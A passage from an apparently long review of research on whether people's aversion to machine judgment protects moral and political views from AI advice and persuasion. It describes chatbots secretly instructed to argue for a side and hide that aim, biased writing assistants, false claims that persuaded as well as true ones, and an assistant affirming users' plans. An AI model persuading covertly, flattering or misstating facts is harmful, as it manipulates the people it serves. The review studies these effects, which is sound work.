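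In the control group, whose members had only chatted with the AI about their hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice, which makes the 75.6% figure less striking. Some participants may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it, and others may have done what they were already planning to do. Some advice, such as to go for more walks, is also easy to follow. The trial had no group of people with similar problems who received no advice, so neither the 75.6% nor the 16-point gap between the groups measures how much the AI changed people's behaviour.

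Luettgau and colleagues say they saw no evidence of algorithm aversion, but they did not include a human adviser for comparison, and people might have followed a human's advice even more often. They also found that people were no less likely to follow advice that was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming, and 62% of those with the most serious problems said they had followed it. In the older research, people typically trusted algorithms less when mistakes would be serious. The results may differ because GPT-4o only gave advice, and participants could choose which of its suggestions to act on.

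None of the three subjects was explicitly moral, though relationship problems often involve questions about what people owe each other. The only evidence on moral judgments in real use is the analysis by Sharma and colleagues. They found that 0.018% of conversations contained signs that someone had acted against their own values on the AI's advice, such as a user saying "it wasn't me" after sending a message the AI wrote. They found no conversation in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgment that was not their own.

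This last result is only mildly reassuring, because Sharma and colleagues could detect a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who gets an angry reply to a message can easily regret sending it, but someone who has absorbed a chatbot's opinion about loyalty has no such prompt to reconsider, and may sincerely regard the opinion as their own.

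### Friends, family and clergy

In October 2026 the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, published a poll of 2,000 British adults. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 21% used chatbots for personal guidance, and the figure was 42% among Generation Z adults, the youngest group. Of those who used AI this way, 54% found it more helpful than their friends and family, and 30% found it equally helpful.

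The 54% applies only to users, who are 21% of British adults, so it amounts to about 11% of all British adults. People who had tried a chatbot, disliked its advice and given up might not have counted as users, which would inflate the approval rate.

In two studies with 695 Americans, people who were more religious, in belief or in practice, were more open to asking AI for moral advice, even though they already have scripture and clergy (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026, *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*). The paper's mediation analysis links this mainly to a general habit of seeking moral guidance from many sources, and only secondarily to seeing AI as a moral authority. People who ask a priest for advice may therefore also ask a chatbot. As with Bigman and Gray's mediation analysis, the figures cannot establish what causes what. In the British trial, religious believers were also more likely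 to report following GPT-4o's advice.

*God or the machine* (2026) reports that more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI, both in a representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and in a sample of 411 religious Americans. This seems to be contrary evidence, but the studies measured different things. Someone can fear what AI will do to society and still ask it about a quarrel with a sister, so believers with such fears may well take moral questions to a chatbot.

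Two surveys of particular religious groups suggest that AI is gaining acceptance even on matters that belong to clergy. IBTimes UK's *Should You Confess Sins to AI?* (2026) describes a survey, published in November, of 1,797 American members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. It found growing openness to discussing ethical dilemmas with AI, and even personal "worthiness", the church's term for whether a member lives up to its standards. Members normally discuss worthiness with a local leader, and church leaders have warned against treating AI as religious guidance. Members' willingness to discuss these matters with a chatbot doesn't mean they would accept its verdict, though. A member might use one to prepare for the conversation with the leader.

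The Barna Group, which surveys Americans about religion, asked more directly about trust. Insights' *New Research From Barna Finds Young Christians Turning to Chatbots* reports that 40% of Generation Z and Millennial respondents said advice from AI was as trustworthy as a pastor's. But a person who trusts neither could also agree, so the answer may partly reflect low trust in pastors.

### The people who do not ask

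Chat logs contain only the questions that people chose to ask, so the people who most resist machine judgment are the least likely to appear in them. The donated histories were even more selective. Of the 932 people who started Cheng and colleagues' survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used a chatbot for personal matters and had had more than 50 conversations with one, and 52 finished the study. Their habits are weak evidence about people who would never consider asking a chatbot.

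Use can therefore grow while resistance stays the same. Suppose that 20 of every 100 adults each ask a chatbot five moral questions a month, and the other 80 refuse on principle. If the 20 start asking ten questions each, a company checking its logs would see the monthly total double from 100 to 200, even though the same 80 people still refuse.

People who don't ask AI for personal advice aren't necessarily resisting it. In July 2025, Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025) asked 2,189 online British adults about six personal uses of AI. Eighteen percent had used it for advice on personal problems, while 70% had used it for none of the six or didn't know. That 70% must include people who had no problem to discuss, preferred to ask a friend, or had never thought of asking AI. The share who had used AI for advice on personal problems was higher in October 2026, at 21%, but this doesn't show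 that use has grown, because Ipsos asked whether people had ever used AI for this, and the two polls differed in other ways.

A trial that assigns people to talk to an AI avoids part of the selection problem. Participants in Luettgau and colleagues' trial had not sought a chatbot's advice on their problem, yet most said they followed it. They had agreed to take part in an online study, so the people most opposed to using AI were probably missing. But many participants would presumably never have taken the problem to a chatbot themselves, which suggests that people who are reluctant to ask an AI for advice may still follow it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found that, on explicitly moral questions, 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still tended to move towards the AI's advice.

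## Would the resistance protect contested value questions?

If people can trust AI advisers less than human ones and still move towards their advice, distrust alone is not much protection. For resistance to machine judgment to protect contested value questions, five things would have to be true:

1. People resist machines on subjective and moral tasks.
2. They see contested value questions as tasks of that kind.
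3. They notice when a machine is making a judgment.
4. Their resistance governs what they believe and do, and not only what they say about machines.
5. The resistance lasts as they get used to AI.

The argument needs all five. For example, a voter's dislike of the idea of machine judgment doesn't protect her if she doesn't notice that her writing assistant keeps suggesting sentences that favour one side.

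### Machines as judges and as advisers

People still object to machines making moral decisions. In 2026, Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants clearly preferred a human to an AI for setting rules on the treatment of workers. We might expect someone who would not let a machine write the law on assisted dying to ignore its opinion of that law too.

A recent experiment on a real moral choice suggests otherwise. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice in a live chat with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was an AI or a person. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human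 adviser and its advice as more convincing, both by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large difference.

The human advisers were weak competition. They were ordinary online participants who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525, and a third of the people they advised did not believe they were talking to a human. The AI's lead in trust and persuasiveness remained when the researchers excluded those people. A thoughtful friend might have done better than GPT-5.5, but most people who consult a chatbot are not comparing it with the best possible human adviser. These ratings give no evidence that they would discount its advice because it came from a machine.

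So the resistance is real when people consider giving a machine authority, and much less certain when the machine only gives advice.

### Value questions that do not seem subjective

Many people treat contested questions, such as whether research on embryonic stem cells is permissible, as matters of opinion. They would presumably find a chatbot's verdict on such a question as out of place as its verdict on whether a joke is funny.

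One of the few studies to compare politics with a matter of taste suggests the opposite. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, Agudo and Matute (2021) ran four experiments with 1,339 participants and a fictitious algorithm. Participants took a fake personality test and all received the same vague report, which made the algorithm seem perceptive. They then viewed photographs of eight people and rated, from 1 to 9, how willing they would be to vote for each one or, in the dating version, to message each one.

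The algorithm favoured four of the eight candidates, either openly, by putting a "+90% compatibility" badge on their photographs, or covertly, by showing participants their faces several times beforehand, since familiar faces tend to seem more appealing. The table gives the difference between favoured and other candidates in standard deviations, with an asterisk marking statistically significant differences.

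| Decision | Open recommendation | Covert recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Voting (Experiments 1 and 2) | 0.56* | 0.11 |
| Dating (Experiment 3) | 0.24 | 0.24* |
| Voting (Experiment 4) | 0.49* | 0.26 |
| Dating (Experiment 4) | 0.21 | 0.41* |

In Agudo and Matute's experiments, an algorithm's open recommendations reliably influenced which political candidates people chose, but only covert recommendations reliably influenced whom they chose to date. They speculate that people accept an algorithm's open advice on politics because political choices seem more objective than romantic ones. If they are right, people's resistance to machine advice is weaker on politics, where protection matters most, than on dating.

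The experiments give that idea only weak support. Agudo and Matute did not measure how objective either choice seemed, and they had no human recommender for comparison. The contrast is also less sharp than it sounds, because in Experiment 3 the open and covert recommendations had the same effect on dating choices (0.24) and only one effect was statistically significant. Experiment 4 provides better evidence of a difference between the two decisions, but its voting task hardly involved values. Participants saw the faces of invented politicians for two seconds, without parties or policies, so they had little to base their choice on except the badge. A voter who knew the candidates' positions on assisted dying would have much more information.

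We have better reason to doubt that everyone sees value questions as subjective. Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, explain that people who hold a view as a moral conviction tend to experience it as a fact about the world, as obvious as two plus two making four, rather than as a preference. Someone with a moral conviction about assisted dying is therefore unlikely to reject a machine's answer on the grounds that the question has no correct answer. A chatbot can also make a value question seem factual to people without such convictions by presenting it as a calculation.

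### Noticing the machine and its opinion

People usually know when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a British experiment from July 2026 in which 98–99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, even in the group that saw no label saying so. Crude attempts to push an opinion are also easy to notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and *The New York Times* reported on it the same month.

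A machine taking sides is harder to notice when it does so with restraint. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

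Users of the modified chatbot agreed slightly more than users of the unmodified one that the service was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased, by 0.13 and 0.12 points on five-point scales. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it no less. The differences are small, partly because four in ten users of the modified chatbot never saw basic income mentioned.

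Writing assistants are a harder case, because their users have not asked for an opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, based on a pre-ChatGPT language model, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

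*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*), so the effect extends to questions people feel strongly about. Neither warning participants about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because both methods can protect people against misinformation.

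An observation in *Reactive Writers* (2026) may explain why. People who write with AI suggestions shift from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the suggested ones. If a suggestion says that the death penalty deters murder, the writer thinks about how to finish the paragraph and may never recall the objection she would otherwise have started with. By the time she states her opinion, the argument is in her own post and partly in her own words. She doesn't experience it as a machine's judgment, so an aversion to machine judgment gives her no reason to discount it.

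Velez and colleagues give a rough idea of how much such a slant can shift attitudes, and for how long, when people discuss a topic directly. In an earlier part of their study, they paid users to talk about social media with the chatbot, which described it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. However, these users were having a conversation rather than receiving suggestions for a half-written sentence.

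*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports much larger effects on moral judgments, of 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, from a chatbot instructed to make people stricter or more lenient. Participants did not realise its purpose and found it as convincing as a neutral chatbot. The study had only 53 participants, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. It also found that the effects grew over the next two weeks, whereas other studies have found that such shifts fade.

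### What people believe and do

The best evidence that people keep their views comes from ordinary use. In the study by Velez and colleagues, views on basic income had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks of hidden arguments. That would be about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote on the policy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

But aversion to machines probably had little to do with it, because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and then only in passing. Velez and colleagues also gave some users of the unmodified chatbot a single conversation openly devoted to changing their minds, and it moved the imagined vote by 21 points.

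Other experiments have found similarly large effects from conversations about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with an AI changed people's preferences between candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections by more than video advertisements typically do. Participants in that study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

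It has been less clear whether machines are more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared newer models with champion debaters, who had eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, which suggests that it won by supplying more information. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a human or an AI, so the experiment shows how persuasive AI can be without a label to provoke resistance.

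### Labels and warnings

Two experiments tested whether such a label would help. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed it to an expert AI, to a human policy expert or to nobody. The message raised support by 9.7 points on average, and by about 1 point less under the AI label than under the human one, a difference that could easily be chance.

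This result rules out a large effect of the label but not a modest one, since the data are compatible with a reduction of almost 3 points. Older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, to give the messages a good chance of persuading people. People may care more about the source on a subject like abortion, where many have firm views.

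Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment adds a live conversation and a wider range of issues. Their 1,500 participants each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and hide that aim. Without a label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points. A prominent AI label, modelled on the disclosure that European Union law has required since August 2026, made no difference, with support rising by 13.1 points. But when the label also showed the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

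A general warning can work nearly as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct a language model to persuade, and that it may then present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in participants' political attitudes by about 48%. Naming the side the model would argue for made no detectable further difference. The warning barely changed participants' general trust in AI.

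People can therefore resist a machine's influence, but they do so when they learn that someone is trying to persuade them. Knowing that they are dealing with a machine is not enough. If ordinary aversion to machine judgment were already making people sceptical of political chatbots, a few sentences of warning should not have reduced the chatbot's influence so much. Even with the chatbot's instructions in front of them, people still moved about half as far as they would have otherwise.

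### Actions and facts

Changing an answer on a slider commits people to nothing, so they might still resist when they have to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. Participants were more likely to sign than people who had a neutral conversation, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 points in another.

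The AI seems mostly to have prompted people to act on values they already held, rather than changing those values. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the models that were best at changing attitudes were not the best at getting signatures.

People can also think well of a machine adviser without changing their behaviour, so stated attitudes to machines are an unreliable guide in both directions. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants admired the AI's advice, but it did not detectably change how much they planned to donate. They planned to give £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and the differences could be chance.

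This influence can threaten people's judgment even though most of it came through arguments. Changing your mind for a good reason is not deference, but the AI's arguments consisted largely of factual claims, about 37 per conversation in the contest with the debaters, and participants could hardly check them during a chat. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Whether participants felt that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

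People in that position defer to the machine on facts even if they reason for themselves about values. Suppose a voter opposes assisted dying only if it puts pressure on disabled people, and a chatbot tells her that a survey abroad found no such pressure. She concludes that the law is acceptable. Her values haven't changed and her reasoning is sound, but if the survey doesn't exist, the chatbot's false claim has determined her conclusion. Reluctance to let a machine make moral judgments would not have prevented this, because she relied on the chatbot only for a factual claim.

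### Whether the resistance lasts

People's stated preferences seem to have changed little, which suggests that resistance may last. Bigman and Gray found in 2018 that people thought machines should not make moral decisions, and Nyilasy and colleagues found a similar preference in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Studies in 2019 and 2025 also both found a link between perceived objectivity and acceptance of machines. These studies show that resistance still exists, but they can't show whether it has weakened, because they asked different people different questions. To find out, researchers would need to ask comparable samples the same questions year after year.

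Velez and colleagues followed the same people over time, but only for a few months. During the first four weeks, before the hidden arguments about basic income began, users' average trust in the new chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5, while their trust in AI generally rose by less. This suggests that trust grows through experience with a particular assistant. But the change was small, and the participants were paid to use the service. Velez and colleagues also found no clear sign that the hidden arguments became more persuasive as the weeks went on.

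Longer-term records of use are less reassuring. People who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues asked for more machine judgment over time, whatever they thought of it.

The influence of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, they surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

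This fading offers some protection, but it is mostly forgetting. If people had come to distrust the AI on reflection, they might have forgotten its arguments faster than a human's, but they did not. Fading also helps little if the conversation happens the day before a referendum, or if people return to the same assistant every week. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

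### People with strong convictions

Research on moral conviction gives the strongest support for the idea that people would protect their values. In one experiment that Novak and Skitka describe, students first reported their view on torturing suspected terrorists for information and how much it reflected a moral conviction. At least a day later, each student joined an online discussion and gave an opinion last, after all the other "students" had taken a different position. Students with stronger moral convictions yielded less to the majority, even when the researchers controlled for other measures of attitude strength.

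Authority also has less influence on people with strong moral convictions. Most people accept a disappointing decision more readily if the authority that made it followed a fair procedure. Novak and Skitka report that this effect is weak or absent among people with a strong moral conviction about the question being decided, such as whether abortion should be legal. According to *The Interaction of Economic Rewards and Moral Convictions*, they are also less likely to yield when told what most people think. A chatbot's claim that "most ethicists agree" should therefore sway them less than it sways others.

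Novak and Skitka's own findings suggest that this could extend to AI. In three studies with 984 people in the United States and India, participants held a view with more conviction when they saw it as an expression of who they were as individuals, but seeing it as an expression of their group made no difference. If giving up a belief feels like giving up part of oneself, it should hardly matter whether the request comes from a friend or a machine. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of conversations between people and language models, also notes decades of research in which beliefs tied to morality or identity resisted persuasion far more than weakly held ones.

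However, chatbots and crowds influence people differently. People go along with a majority partly to avoid standing out, and someone with a strong conviction may be more willing to stand out. The experiment by Venerina and colleagues showed that people feel little of this pressure from a machine. A chatbot mainly supplies information and arguments, so a willingness to stand out may not help people resist it.

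The persuasion experiments offer some indirect evidence. In the contest with human experts, 48% of the people who at first opposed the AI's position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various kinds of human persuader. But people can oppose a policy without having a moral conviction about it, and the debaters had picked the issues they thought would be easiest to argue. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the single open conversation seemed to have less effect on people with more extreme views about basic income, although this depended on how the researchers analysed the data. It is reasonable to expect that conviction gives some protection against AI persuasion, but none of these experiments measured how much.

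Conviction best protects people who would seldom consult a chatbot. Undecided people lack that protection, and they have the most reason to consult one. In earlier experiments, people who were less sure of themselves also tended to be more open to advice.

Another problem is that conviction protects a belief regardless of where it came from. Someone who forms a view on assisted dying through a month of conversations with a chatbot, and comes to feel that it is part of who they are, may then resist friends who try to change their mind as firmly as if they had worked out the view alone.

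### One adviser for many people

Even a modest influence could matter if it pushed everyone the same way. Suppose a country is about to vote on legalising assisted dying, and 30% of voters consult the same assistant, whose answers favour it. If one in ten of those voters switches from no to yes as a result, support rises by 3 percentage points, which would be enough to pass a measure that otherwise had 49% of the vote.

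Now suppose that the same 30% talk to friends, doctors and clergy, and are just as easily swayed, but that 55% of these advisers favour legalisation and 45% oppose it. Some voters switch to yes and others to no, and most of the changes cancel out:

net change = share who consult × share who switch × (share of advice in favour − share against)

| Source of advice | Voters who consult it | Of those, how many switch | Advice for and against | Net change in support |
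|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant | 30% | 10% | 100% and 0% | 3 points |
| One assistant, with users twice as resistant | 30% | 5% | 100% and 0% | 1.5 points |
| Many human advisers | 30% | 10% | 55% and 45% | 0.3 points |

These invented numbers illustrate how little individual resistance can do to limit a shared adviser's influence. If resistance halved the share of people who switch, from 10% to 5%, the assistant would still have five times the net effect of the human advisers. The share would have to fall to 1% for the effects to be equal.

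The example makes the danger look larger than it may be. Human advisers are not independent of one another, since friends read the same newspapers and members of a congregation hear the same sermon. On some questions, their advice could be as one-sided as a chatbot's. People also use different assistants, and seldom for this purpose. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. (Broader political and social subjects came up in about 5.75%. Both figures are shares of conversations, and the share of people who ever discuss such subjects could be much higher.)

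An assistant may not give everyone the same advice. When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 directly how to split the £97, it gave everything to charity 20 times out of 20. Yet when it suggested an amount in conversations with participants, the average was £36.70, almost exactly what human advisers suggested. It had adapted to the people it was talking to, affirming what they were planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An assistant that behaved like this during the referendum might not change the overall vote at all, but it could leave voters on both sides more certain.

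A company could change that with a hidden instruction, which was all the experiment on basic income needed. A passing remark did little, but a deliberate effort could go further. Velez and colleagues argue that such an effort would be easier to detect, because outsiders can repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and see whether its answers have shifted. These checks would protect voters better than their own suspicion of machines, because they would not depend on each voter noticing the shift.

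### The cost of resisting

Resistance to machines could also keep people from good advice. Across nine trials cited by Velez and colleagues, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Someone who refused to listen to a machine would have missed that correction, and could likewise miss a relevant point on a value question. A person who has never considered how an assisted dying law might affect disabled people is better off hearing about it from a chatbot than not at all.

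People who ignore machines may listen to other people rather than think for themselves, and those people have agendas and blind spots too. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* reports preliminary evidence that people conform less when their values are at stake, but it also describes an experiment in which participants went along with the majority on moral dilemmas. In another, participants agreed with a group's choice of punishment for sexual harassment 46% of the time when the punishment was inappropriate. *Online Moral Conformity*, which concerns the influence of strangers in a video meeting, identifies group norms as a consistent influence on what people think is right or wrong. In a town where everyone holds the same view of assisted dying, a chatbot may be the only adviser to present the opposing view.

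Moral conviction has a similar drawback. It can help someone resist a chatbot with a hidden agenda, but it can also make them ignore a fact that should change their mind. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* links it to an unwillingness to compromise and to avoiding information that might challenge a belief. Novak and Skitka add that people with strong convictions are more accepting of deception, and even violence, for their cause.

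Ideally, people would resist bad arguments and accept good ones from any source. Warnings about persuasion may not achieve this. Orchinik and Rand's participants changed their minds less after reading a warning, but the experiment did not show whether they had become better at spotting weak arguments or had discounted everything the AI told them. A warning that made people equally suspicious of manipulative and accurate AI would protect their existing opinions, including the mistaken ones. Orchinik and Rand call for research on how to reduce the influence of manipulative AI without losing the benefits of accurate AI.
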